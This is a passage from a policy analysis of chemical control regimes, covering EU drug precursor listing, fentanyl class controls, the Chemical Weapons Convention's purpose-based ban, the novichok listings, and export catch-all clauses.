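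The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the slow pace in 2021. The delay left some technologies uncontrolled for years, but the Act also requires officials to consider whether other countries are developing a technology and whether a control would hurt American research. Nobody can answer those questions for machine learning as a whole, because the answers differ between products. The Bureau had also seen what happened when it proposed a licence requirement for a broadly defined kind of software in 2015, three years before its 2018 notice.

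### Three causes of drift

What a definition covers can drift when the technology changes, when firms describe their products differently, or when authorities read the rule differently, and each of these causes needs a different fix.

A definition can become outdated as technology changes. For example, new ways of training AI made the H20 chip more useful than its processing score suggested. Officials can fix some of these problems by routinely revising the definitions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records that members raised one limit for computers from 16 to 29 on the arrangement's scale of processing speed. A control can also stop being useful even though its wording is still accurate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed certain silicone fluids from its list, following a Wassenaar decision, because countries outside the arrangement had learned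 to make them.

Relabelling, unlike reformulation, changes only a product's description. The European Commission reports that traffickers misclassify designer precursors as other products and mislabel the packages. Rewriting the definition doesn't prevent this, so inspectors have to test the contents.

Honest relabelling is harder to deal with. Both American software controls used the phrase "specially designed", which makes coverage depend partly on what the developer intended to make. The developer's account may be the best evidence of that intention. The EU's definition of emotion recognition can be disputed in a similar way, because it excludes detecting physical states such as tiredness.

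Authorities can also disagree about how an unchanged definition applies to an unchanged product. For mixtures, EU law uses a test of recoverability like the 1988 convention's, but it also counts "economically viable means" of extraction. Meetings of the Commission's expert group in 2023 and 2024 showed that national authorities had different views on which mixtures the test covers. Chemists who agree on what a mixture contains could still disagree about whether extraction is economically viable, because that depends on equipment, skill and the price of the drug.

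A company may therefore face controls on a mixture in one EU country but not in a neighbouring one. One company also had to register for its work in one country but not for identical work in another, because the two authorities interpreted "placing on the market" differently. In a survey for the Commission, 15 of 27 national authorities said that countries apply or enforce the precursor rules unevenly, though differences in staff and money are partly responsible.

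The Commission believes that traffickers exploit this unevenness, noting that 40 per cent of the key precursors seized in 2023 were intercepted at an EU border outside the destination country. This is weak evidence, because a few large ports handle goods for the whole continent, and a border where customs officers seize a shipment is unlikely to be the weakest.

A fixed percentage would settle most arguments about mixtures, but it would also bring back the 29 per cent veltrine product. EU authorities could instead publish shared rulings on particular mixtures. That would keep the recoverability test and give companies the same answer in every country, although each new product would need its own ruling.

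## Listing whole families, listing faster and requiring reports

Shared rulings can settle what a listing covers, but they do not help with chemicals that nobody has listed yet. Officials can predict some of these chemicals and list them before anyone uses them, because drug makers usually create a designer precursor by making a fairly simple change to a controlled chemical that they can easily reverse later. One way to do this is family listing, which means controlling a described group of related substances instead of naming each one.

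### Three ways to describe the same chemicals

Suppose the Precursor Board wants to cover the likely substitutes for veltrine. It can name them one by one, which gives companies certainty but covers only the ones its chemists have thought of. It can describe a family, such as "veltrine with any side chain of up to six units". Or it can publish a general formula, which is a drawing of veltrine's core with some open positions and a list of the groups that may fill each one.

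A short formula can cover many chemicals. If three groups can fill the first position, five the second and four the third, the formula covers 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 chemicals. Allowing two more groups in the second position raises the total to 84. Most of those chemicals may never have been made, but one could be a useful dye.

Experts from EU bodies, Belgium and the Netherlands compared the three methods on real precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, and the European Commission published the results with its impact assessment. They started from a list of 110 named chemicals, then tried to cover the same chemicals with family descriptions and with a formula.

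| Method | Chemicals covered from the named list | Other chemicals covered |
|---|---|---|
| Individual names | 110 | 0 |
| Families | 92 | 56 |
| General formula | 104 | 73 |

The family descriptions miss 18 chemicals on the list, and the formula misses 6. The counts are slightly unreliable. The Commission gives the formula's total as 173, although 104 plus 73 is 177, and its notes on the separate families add up to 63 extra chemicals, not 56.

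The formula misses a few known precursors because they look very different from the rest, and covering them would make it much more complicated. The Board could list any missing chemicals by name. A family description plus the 18 chemicals it misses would cover 166 chemicals, and the formula plus the 6 it misses would cover about 183.

The extra chemicals are the main benefit of these methods, because some may be the next substitutes, but also the main risk, because some may have legal uses. For some families, the experts found no size limit that would separate likely precursors from other chemicals, and they warned that the description "would inevitably include substances with legal use". They gave no count for those families, so the figure of 56 probably understates how many chemicals a full family listing would cover.

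A formula has the advantage of being unambiguous, and software can check whether a chemical fits it. Two EU countries use formulas for new recreational drugs, with lists of exempt substances, but the Commission knew of no country that had used one for precursors. But a customs officer still has to find out which chemical a shipment contains, and national authorities told the Commission that they could not enforce a listing in practice unless it clearly identified the substances.

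### From one UN resolution to many national lists

In 2020 the INCB suggested that governments list closely related chemicals together, assess new ones faster, and create a category for chemicals with no known legitimate use. Authorities could then seize chemicals in that category without having to monitor a legal trade that barely exists.

In March 2022, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs passed resolution 65/3, which encouraged governments that control a chemical to consider also controlling related ones that people could readily convert into it or use instead.

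In March 2024 the same body applied this approach to the international list. Its members voted unanimously to control 16 related precursors, and the controls took effect that December. This departed from the convention's requirement of frequent criminal use, but a government is unlikely to bring a legal challenge because the vote was unanimous. The members still named every chemical, so a closely related chemical outside the 16 remained free of international control.

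Several countries have gone further in their own laws. The table shows examples from the Commission's survey.

| Country | What it controls besides the named precursor |
|---|---|
| Argentina | One family of derivatives of an amphetamine precursor |
| Canada | All "derivatives and analogues" of several precursors |
| China | One whole family of derivatives for each of two precursors, since September 2024 |
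| Mexico | Derivatives of one precursor, which officials and the chemical industry named individually |
| United States | Families of derivatives for some precursors, including one used for fentanyl |

Canada's wording is the broadest, but a court may need expert witnesses to decide what counts as an analogue. Mexican officials chose to list chemicals by name to avoid legal loopholes, and accepted the risk that any chemical they left off would remain legal. The Commission presents these laws as carrying out the 2022 resolution, but Argentina's decree dates from 2019, so the resolution partly endorsed what some governments were already doing.

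The Commission offers no measurements of how these precursor laws have affected trafficking. It argues mainly from experience with finished drugs, above all fentanyl.

### China's control of all fentanyl-type drugs

China controlled 25 fentanyl-type drugs individually before switching to a class control, which covers every drug that fits a general description. It announced the change in April 2019, and the control took effect on 1 May. The United States had introduced its own class control in February 2018.

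The controls seem to have worked against new variants. The Commission cites US Justice Department testimony that class control significantly slowed the appearance of new fentanyl-type drugs on the illicit market. The department had a reason to stress this success, because it wanted Congress to make the temporary American control permanent. Still, the claim is plausible, since a small change to the drug no longer made it legal.

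Sellers then had less reason to invent new variants and more reason to sell ingredients. American seizures of fentanyl in the post fell steeply, but total seizures by US Customs and Border Protection, mostly at the Mexican border, rose from about 1.3 tonnes in fiscal year 2019 to about 5.1 tonnes in 2021. In June 2023 the Justice Department charged several Chinese companies with supplying fentanyl precursors.

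China began controlling the three fentanyl precursors on 1 September 2024, almost two years after they came under international control in November 2022. For more than five years after the class control began, Chinese companies could therefore sell these ingredients more freely than the drug itself.

The order of events fits a shift from drugs to precursors, but nobody can measure how large the shift was. Sellers did not have to declare shipments of unlisted chemicals, so there is no reliable count of the trade before 2019. Mexican groups were already making fentanyl by then, and their output might have grown anyway. The pandemic also disrupted international post in 2020, which probably accounts for part of the fall in postal seizures. The evidence that the class control reduced direct sales from China is fairly good, but there is weaker evidence that it caused the precursor trade to grow.

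Drug makers can also switch to a different class of drug. Nitazenes, another group of synthetic opioids, have spread in Europe and North America since 2019, and China put the whole group under control in July 2025. Listing a family makes the easiest substitutions illegal, but drug makers can still start from an earlier ingredient or move to an unrelated drug.

### What a longer list costs

For its reform, the European Commission compared a moderate ban on 110 to 200 designer precursors with a wider ban on 300 to 400. It estimated that companies would spend €7.7 million checking their products against the moderate list and €20.5 million against the wider one.

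Both estimates use the earlier figure of an hour and a half per chemical, which is realistic for a chemical with a registry number. For chemicals that a law describes in other ways, companies told the Commission they would need 7 to 12 hours, because someone trained in chemistry has to do the work by hand. The lower estimate corresponds to about 120 chemicals and 1,200 companies. If each company spent 7 to 12 hours per chemical, the cost would be €36 million to €62 million.

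The true figure is probably in between. Checking a whole family at once should take less time than checking each member separately, and some companies already use software that searches for chemical structures, at a one-time cost of up to €4,000. Smaller firms use such software less, so the Commission suggests that the EU's drugs agency could provide a free tool. The reform would also cut other paperwork. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, an official summary of the proposal, puts the expected saving at €25.27 million a year, so less than three years of savings would cover even a €62 million cost.

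The Commission has a fairly strong case for preferring the moderate ban. It expects either version to reduce trafficking in designer precursors by about 60 per cent for two years. The wider ban might go longer without an update, but it could raise national authorities' enforcement costs by up to 50 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the moderate one. Of 27 authorities that gave an opinion, only 6 wanted to extend advance listing as far as possible, while 13 wanted a limited extension or none.

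If trafficking fell by 60 per cent for two years and then recovered completely, the average reduction over ten years would be 12 per cent, while companies would bear the cost of checking for the whole decade. The Commission cites research by Benjamin Blemings and Scott Cunningham, who argue that American controls brought temporary gains but imposed permanent costs on legal trade. Even a brief shortage can do lasting good, however. Cunningham and Keith Finlay found that fewer children entered foster care when methamphetamine became scarce in the 1990s.

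It will be hard to tell whether the reform has worked. One of the Commission's targets is to cut seizures of unlisted precursors by 60 per cent from an average of 194 tonnes a year. Some of that fall would happen automatically, because a chemical that joins the list stops counting as unlisted even if traffickers keep using it. The reform could also lead to more toxic waste if drug makers have to use more distant relatives of a listed chemical. Making a kilogram of ecstasy already leaves about 58 kilograms of such waste.

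### Access for researchers

Hardly anyone uses designer precursors legally. In the EU, 105 organisations hold licences for them, and declared legal use averaged about 70 kilograms a year between 2018 and 2022. One supplier of test compounds to pharmaceutical laboratories told the Commission's consultants that its transactions seldom exceeded 5 to 10 milligrams.

The proposal would be easier for researchers than the present system, because they could notify the authorities before using a small quantity and would need a licence only for larger amounts. The licence costs companies an average of €232, so fees are unlikely to stop much research.

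Uncertainty about what is banned may be a bigger obstacle. A chemist looking for a new medicine can make a compound with no registry number and then has to work out whether it belongs to a banned family. The wider the family description, the more often this will happen. In the Commission's survey, 15 companies reported harmful side effects from the growth of designer precursors, and 6 of them said restricted access to some substances had made research harder or more expensive.

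The Commission expects no economic effect on innovation once the exemptions apply. That may be right, but the survey was small and could not count projects that researchers never started. The exemptions also create a minor loophole for criminals, who could split an illegal purchase into many small orders, though the Commission expects shipping costs to make this unattractive.

### How much time a faster procedure could save

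For the nine precursors that came under EU control in September 2026, the transition period for industry took up more than half of the time between the adoption of the listing and the start of the controls. Eight of the nine are ingredients for synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants, and the other is an ingredient for amphetamine. The need for controls was clear, since authorities had dismantled 53 cathinone production sites in 2023, most of them in Poland, according to the EUDA.

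The proposed urgency procedure would let a listing take effect before the objection period ends. The Commission estimates this would save three months. It also wants countries to report significant seizures immediately instead of quarterly, which it says would give the EUDA critical data 4 to 18 months sooner. National authorities objected that they might have to report the same seizure to both the EU and the UN.

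The Commission's target is much less ambitious than those estimates suggest. It wants to cut the time between detecting a new precursor and responding to it from 14 months to 10. By the same calculation as for veltrine, drug makers who need three months to switch would still have a legal alternative 77 per cent of the time, down from 82 per cent.

The best evidence for acting early comes from ecstasy precursors. Authorities had recorded incidents with two of them since 2013, but the EU did not list them until late 2020. Seizures, which had been about 8 tonnes a year, fell to 51 kilograms by 2023. In 2022 the EU listed two other designer precursors only one or two years after they were first seized. By 2023, authorities were no longer seizing one of them, and seizures of the other had fallen to around 500 kilograms, roughly a tenth of the 2021 amount.

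The Commission concludes that the newer chemicals never had time to become established. But seizures of the older pair fell by more than 99 per cent after listing, so the long delay did not make those chemicals harder to suppress. The delay did harm because drug makers could use them with much less risk during the seven years before listing.

### The EU proposal in late 2026

The Commission presented its proposal on 3 December 2025. It would replace the two regulations that now govern trade within the EU and with other countries (Bąkowski, *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, 2026). Two parliamentary committees backed a draft by 85 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (The Brussels Times, 4 November 2026).

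The committees kept the ban on designer precursors and added several measures. Online marketplaces would have to check that sellers had the necessary authorisation before publishing their listings. Smaller businesses would pay lower licence fees, and some public-interest research bodies could have theirs reduced or waived.

They also wanted to let a country temporarily restrict a new substance that posed a serious or imminent threat, while the Commission took up to three months to assess whether the whole EU should act. This could be faster than any EU procedure, since one government could respond as soon as its police found something new. But traffickers could bring the substance in through other EU countries until those countries restricted it too.

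The Albanian news site 24 Ore reported in *BE-ja shtrëngon kontrollet mbi kimikatet që prodhojnë drogë, ndalohen prekursorët 'dizajner'* (2026) that negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on stricter rules on 7 December 2026. According to the headline, the rules ban designer precursors. Both institutions must still formally approve such an agreement before it can become law.

### Export notices, monitoring lists and reports from companies

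Authorities can also learn about suspicious trade from the companies involved. For example, the export notices described earlier let officials in the importing country check the buyer and object before a shipment leaves.

The Commission's proposal would keep the notices but end the waiting period for exporters. It would also automate export authorisations, which companies apply for about 31,000 times a year, spending around five and a half hours on each application. The proposal would save them money, but the waiting period gives an importing country time to object. The Commission considers the risk manageable because exporters would still need a licence or registration. However, the danger often lies with the buyer, and a licence only shows that the exporter is legitimate.

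For unlisted chemicals, the EU has a voluntary monitoring list, which names substances that companies should watch but imposes no legal duties. National authorities share the list only with companies they trust, presumably to avoid telling drug makers which chemicals are attracting attention, so a company that sells one of these chemicals may never learn that the chemical is on the list. Under the proposal, the EUDA would run a new information repository, which should give more companies guidance.

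Companies must report suspicious transactions in listed chemicals, such as an order from a new customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for. Sixteen EU countries received 324 such reports in 2023. That year, authorities recorded about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors diverted from legal trade, nearly six for every report.

The Commission treats this gap as a sign that companies report too little. It may be right, because some companies do not know the rules or the common ways of making drugs, and a company that reports a customer may lose the sale. But the two numbers measure different things, since a single dishonest buyer could account for many seizures and a good report could prevent several.

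Three countries received roughly two-thirds of the reports, while seven said they had received none. Germany, Spain and France have almost 60 per cent of the EU's licensed or registered precursor companies, and four countries have fewer than five each. The Commission does not name the three countries with the most reports. If they are Germany, Spain and France, their share of the reports is roughly in line with their share of the companies, and need not mean that they are more vigilant than the others.

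Requiring more reports could help with unlisted chemicals that have ordinary uses, but it would do little about designer precursors, which rarely enter legal trade. The Brussels Times reports that the parliamentary committees wanted companies to report suspicious transactions, thefts and significant disappearances involving unlisted precursors as well.

### Why one weak border matters

Goods can move through the EU without customs checks once they have entered it, so traffickers need to get past only one border. Suppose 26 countries each intercept 10 per cent of illegal shipments and one intercepts 1 per cent. The average of the 27 rates is about 9.7 per cent, but if traffickers find the weak country and send everything through it, authorities will intercept only 1 per cent. Stricter checks in the other 26 countries would then make no difference.

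Real traffickers do not know the interception rates so precisely, and a longer route costs more and creates other risks. But authorities stopped 40 per cent of the key precursors seized in 2023 at a border outside the destination country, which shows how heavily each country depends on inspections by others. Investigators from the EUDA, Europol and the EU's anti-fraud office also told the Commission that criminals exploit weak entry points.

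The weaknesses are partly due to a lack of resources. Of 37 national authorities in the Commission's survey, 11 said they lacked the capacity to enforce the rules properly. Some entry points have no equipment for detecting precursors, and listing more substances will not help officers who cannot identify them. The EU has set aside more than €200 million for customs equipment, though not only for detecting precursors.

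National lists also make controls uneven. The Netherlands bans some designer precursors that the EU has not listed, which protects the Dutch market but leaves the same chemicals legal elsewhere. One country was reluctant for the EU to list chemicals that the country had already banned, because it feared that the EU's licensing rules would be weaker than its own ban.

Sharing information may help more than making every law identical. In March 2024, customs officers at Liège airport in Belgium seized 2.5 tonnes of designer precursors after EU countries analysed advance cargo data together. The Commission says the seizure was possible only because the new import system allows this joint analysis. This is a single case, but the amount equalled about 2 per cent of all the designer precursors EU authorities seized in the previous year.

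## Bans defined by purpose, and catch-all clauses for unlisted items

Even a list of whole chemical families covers only chemicals described in advance. A law that instead forbids a purpose covers every chemical held for that purpose, including ones that nobody has made yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its ban this way and uses lists for something else.

### Two tools in one convention

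Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion.

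The convention permits toxic chemicals for a broad range of purposes, including industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity, and law enforcement. But a toxic chemical is illegal under the convention unless it fits one of the exceptions. The veltrine entry starts from the opposite default, because a chemical that the Precursor Board has not listed is legal.

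The words "types and quantities" matter because inspectors cannot observe intentions and must infer them from the chemicals they find. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but five tonnes would be strong evidence of another purpose, even if its director denied it.

The three schedules list the chemicals that members must declare and open to routine inspection. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use that were developed or used mainly as weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students at a model UN conference. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses and impose lighter duties. Members must also declare plants that make large amounts of many unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them.

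A chemical can therefore be on a schedule without being a weapon, or be a weapon without being on a schedule.

| Example | Chemical weapon? | On a schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| A few grams of a listed nerve agent for testing gas masks | No | Yes |
| Five tonnes of the same agent with no permitted purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Chlorine at a waterworks | No | No |
| Chlorine in a bomb | Yes | No |

The convention binds states, so each member has to write the ban into its own criminal law. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* copies the convention's definition almost word for word, though most of the Act came into force only in July 2005. Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* creates separate offences for chemical weapons and Schedule 1 chemicals.

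### The Salisbury poisoning and the 2019 listing

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. They used a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with discarded poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement.

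The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list novichoks in 2018, but the Salisbury attack still broke the convention because the poison was a toxic chemical and murder is not a permitted purpose. Britain could therefore accuse Russia of a breach without first persuading other countries to add novichoks to the schedules. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison within six weeks.

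The omission did leave a gap in the inspections, because the schedules did not require countries to declare novichoks or the laboratories that made them. In November 2019 the members agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1. This was their first change to the schedules, and it took effect on 7 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains that, as a result, members now have to declare the agent that poisoned Skripal. The Russian news site Meduza (2020) reported that countries that had made the newly listed chemicals, or planned to, had to give the locations of the facilities in October 2020, and that inspections would follow in 2021.

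Listing the novichoks took 27 months from the poisoning, about as long as some of the slower drug precursor listings. The delay did less harm because using a novichok as a weapon was illegal throughout, whereas an unlisted drug precursor is often legal to trade until its listing takes effect.

A second poisoning soon showed that a longer list can still miss an agent. In August 2020, less than eleven weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The OPCW (2020) found that the poison had similar structural characteristics to chemicals in two of the new entries but "is not listed in the Annex on Chemicals". It fell outside even the new entries that describe whole families of chemicals, but the general purpose criterion covered it. Nobody has shown that the poisoners chose the agent because it was unlisted, and they may simply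 have used what they had.

The new entries also depend on honest declarations. Russia denies ever having had a novichok programme, so it says it has nothing to declare. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether the listing solved the convention's compliance problems or "only temporarily masked" them. "Masked" is probably closer to the truth, because listing lets inspectors check the work that countries declare but does not show them where a hidden laboratory is.

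### The convention's record

The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest success is the destruction of the stockpiles that members declared. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them as OPCW inspectors watched in July 2023, 11 years after the convention's final deadline. Still, no drug precursor control has come close to eliminating its target.

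The convention was only partly responsible for this. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making them and to destroy most of their stocks. Chemical weapons had also become much less useful to countries with nuclear weapons and modern air forces. Unlike the closure of American methamphetamine laboratories, disarmament left no paying customers looking for a replacement. The convention did give each country a way to check that its rivals were disarming too.

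The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose, but it has no schedules and no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The comparison with chemical weapons is rough, since a biological weapons programme is easier to hide than thousands of tonnes of nerve agent. But it suggests that a broad definition achieves little if nobody can check compliance.

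Neither the chemical convention's list nor its purpose-based ban stopped chemical attacks in Syria. The country agreed to join in 2013 to avert the threat of American air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. But Syrian forces used a listed nerve agent in 2017 and repeatedly dropped chlorine, an unlisted chemical, on rebel-held towns.

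Chlorine is a hard case for a purpose test. Waterworks and factories use so much of it that no schedule includes it, and a large stock doesn't show what its owner intends. Investigators had to infer the purpose from how the chlorine had been used. After an attack in the town of Douma killed 43 people in April 2018, they studied gas cylinders, damaged buildings, medical evidence and flight activity. In January 2023, nearly five years after the attack, an OPCW team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's.

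Proof was slow, and enforcement was also weak. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed Syria for several attacks. OPCW members then gave the organisation its own power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step made President Assad's government give up its remaining weapons.

Much more changed after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. That August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The bombs had been illegal for more than a decade, but inspectors could reach them only after the government changed. In November, the new government announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile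 under OPCW verification, as Shatta (2026) reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

Any member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in that member's territory. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

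Members have also disagreed about what counts as a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating drug into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. Members argued for years over whether this was law enforcement under the convention. In 2021, a majority of the OPCW members that voted declared that spraying such drugs into the air is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia opposed the decision.

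### What the OPCW's working group on AI concluded

AI could make the lists less complete by helping people find toxic chemicals that nobody has considered. In 2025 the OPCW asked 15 scientists and other experts to examine this risk and how its own staff could use AI. The OPCW published their report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026.

The group wrote that thousands of potential relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal but "fall outside current control parameters". It also cited a 2022 study in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that the model predicted would be highly toxic. These predictions don't show that the molecules would work as weapons, and most may be impossible to make or useless. But OPCW members needed 27 months to add four entries after the Salisbury attack, so they can't realistically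 list thousands of chemicals one at a time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention can ban a chemical weapon without listing the chemical. Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so a poison that an AI model designed and a robot made would be a chemical weapon if someone intended it as one. Listing thousands of hypothetical chemicals would mostly produce declarations that nobody has any.

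The OPCW group warned of "blind spots" in the inspection system if someone made a known agent from unlisted ingredients. It recommended that OPCW staff explore AI tools for mapping the chemicals around known agents, so that they could prepare detection and protection before an attack. Such a map would be dangerous if it leaked. But staff need better information even about listed chemicals. So little is public about the four entries added in 2020 that staff find it hard to choose suitable protective and detection equipment.

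Automated laboratories create another difficulty, because their customers may never buy chemicals or equipment. Customers of a "cloud laboratory" send instructions over the internet, and machines elsewhere run the experiment. Authorities who watch purchases would therefore see only part of the activity. The group suggested that the OPCW draw up warning signs of misuse for governments and keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical production. Companies could check who their customers are, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test models for dangerous abilities before release.

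These are mostly suggestions to others, because the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. None of the group's 16 recommendations would change the convention's definition of a chemical weapon, but that does not show that the scientists found the definition adequate. They kept to scientific and technical questions and left political ones to the Director-General and the member states, according to the OPCW slide presentation *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

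### Catch-all clauses in export law

Export controls mostly rely on lists, but many countries have added a purpose test as a backstop. A catch-all clause lets officials control an unlisted item, or requires an exporter to seek permission to export it, when somebody knows or suspects that the buyer will use it for a prohibited purpose.

Iraq's weapons programmes were the main reason governments adopted catch-all clauses. During the 1980s Iraq bought machine tools, chemicals and electronics from Western companies, many of them unlisted or just below a technical limit. In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush announced controls on exports of any item the exporter knew was destined for chemical, biological or missile programmes. UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war found a nuclear programme that had also relied heavily on imports. European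 countries introduced similar clauses, and the EU included one in its first common export rules, which applied from 1995.

The EU's current clause works in up to three ways, depending on who has the information:

- **Officials inform the exporter.** If they tell a company that an unlisted item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, the company needs a licence.
- **The exporter knows.** A company that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.
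- **The exporter suspects.** Each EU country can choose to extend its controls to companies that merely have grounds for suspicion.

In Britain, an exporter with grounds for suspicion also needs a licence, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that the use is innocent. In American law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a company cannot avoid the controls by deliberately not asking questions.

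Suppose a company receives an order for an ordinary industrial pump. The buyer is a trading firm that will not name the final user, declines the usual installation service and wants a much better pump than its stated business requires. The exporter should ask more questions and, if the answers are poor, contact the authorities. A licensing officer can then check the buyer's name against intelligence reports and other countries' refusals. The officer has to judge whether the risk justifies stopping the sale, but does not have to prove a crime.

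The exporter and the officer need each other because orders for weapons programmes are so rare that most suspicious orders are innocent. If one order in 10,000 is for a weapons programme, and warning signs appear in 90 per cent of those orders and 1 per cent of innocent ones, about 100 innocent orders in every 10,000 would look suspicious. Fewer than one suspicious order in 100 would be dangerous. A company that refused every suspicious order would lose a lot of honest business. An officer with intelligence about the buyers could clear most of these orders and concentrate on the few that remain.

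A catch-all control can also be much faster than a listing. The American government restricted several of Nvidia's chips by telling the company in a private letter that it needed a licence, without publishing a new technical limit first. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor may go on selling a similar product until it gets a letter too.

Since 2021 the EU has had another catch-all clause, which covers unlisted surveillance technology. An exporter must notify the authorities if its own checks show that a buyer intends to use a product for internal repression or serious human rights violations. This avoids much of the trouble with defining "intrusion software", because the duty depends on the buyer's purpose as well as the product's functions. The clause still relies on governments to refuse the licence, and Italy's earlier approval of Hacking Team's exports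 suggests that some may not.

### Why the EU's precursor catch-all failed

The EU also has a catch-all clause for drug precursors, but the European Commission reports that it "did not prove successful" for unlisted chemicals. EU law requires countries to give their authorities certain powers over listed precursors, such as demanding information about orders and entering business premises. Each country can choose whether to extend those powers to unlisted chemicals.

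The European Commission describes three problems with the catch-all clause for unlisted chemicals. Only a few countries chose to use it. Officials struggle to find enough evidence to justify stepping in when a chemical is not on the list. In trade with countries outside the EU, the clause lets authorities stop an import or export but not seize the goods. A trafficker whose shipment is turned back keeps the chemicals and can try another route.

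The evaluation behind this finding is partly confidential, so outsiders can't check how often authorities used the clause. The Commission also wanted a new law when it repeated the finding in 2025. But its explanation is convincing, because two of the three faults are in the clause's wording. A clause that bound every country and allowed seizure might have worked better.

Evidence would still be a problem, although a test of "types and quantities" could help. Customs officers at Liège seized 2.5 tonnes of designer precursors, enough to meet declared legal demand in the whole EU for about 35 years. A buyer would have struggled to explain that quantity. Officers would still have to identify the chemical before they could compare the amount with its legal uses.

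Export catch-alls also benefit from honest sellers who can report suspicious orders, an advantage that better drafting could not give to precursor controls. A pump maker has a factory, a reputation and other customers, so it has good reasons to report a strange order. Designer precursors seldom have an honest seller, so a catch-all clause for them can only help officials who find the goods themselves.

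### The case against purpose tests

Critics object that purpose tests are vague and that prosecutors find them hard to use. A company can check a list in minutes, but it may never be sure what a customer intends. Some companies respond by refusing all orders from certain countries, which hurts innocent buyers. Officials could also use a vague power to favour one exporter over another.

A broad definition can cover conduct that its drafters never had in mind. In the United States, Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car, letter box and door knob of a woman who had an affair with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law's definition of a chemical weapon closely follows Article II of the convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because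 it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover such a local crime. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought the words of the law plainly covered what Bond had done.

A seller's knowledge can be hard to prove, even in a grave case. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a precursor for chemical weapons. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show he knew of Iraq's genocidal intent. In Britain, three executives of the machine tool maker Matrix Churchill went on trial in 1992, accused of hiding the military purpose of exports to Iraq. The case collapsed after a former minister's evidence undermined the claim that they had deceived the government.

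A list of controlled items makes violations easier to prosecute. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of sending a common solvent to Syria without licences. EU rules required a licence for that solvent above a certain purity, so prosecutors had to show what the companies had shipped and where, but didn't have to prove what the buyers wanted it for.

Defenders of purpose tests rarely propose to do without lists. A list gives companies certainty about everyday trade, and a purpose test extends the law to items that the list leaves out. Kiribati's two offences work this way. Prosecutors who can show that someone had a Schedule 1 chemical without permission may not need to prove a plan to use it. They can still bring a case over an unlisted chemical, but they have to prove more.

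The objection is also weaker outside the criminal courts. A licensing officer can refuse a sale on reasonable suspicion, and the exporter loses an order but does not face prison. OPCW members could condemn the attack on Navalny without identifying who carried it out. A purpose test is least useful when the quantity is ordinary, the buyer is hidden and the only sanction is prison.

### Trade limits on countries outside a treaty

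Neither a list nor a purpose test stops a company from moving to a country that has not joined the treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, reduces the incentive to move. Its members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to non-members from 1993. They later banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A factory that moved to a non-member would therefore have lost most of its customers.

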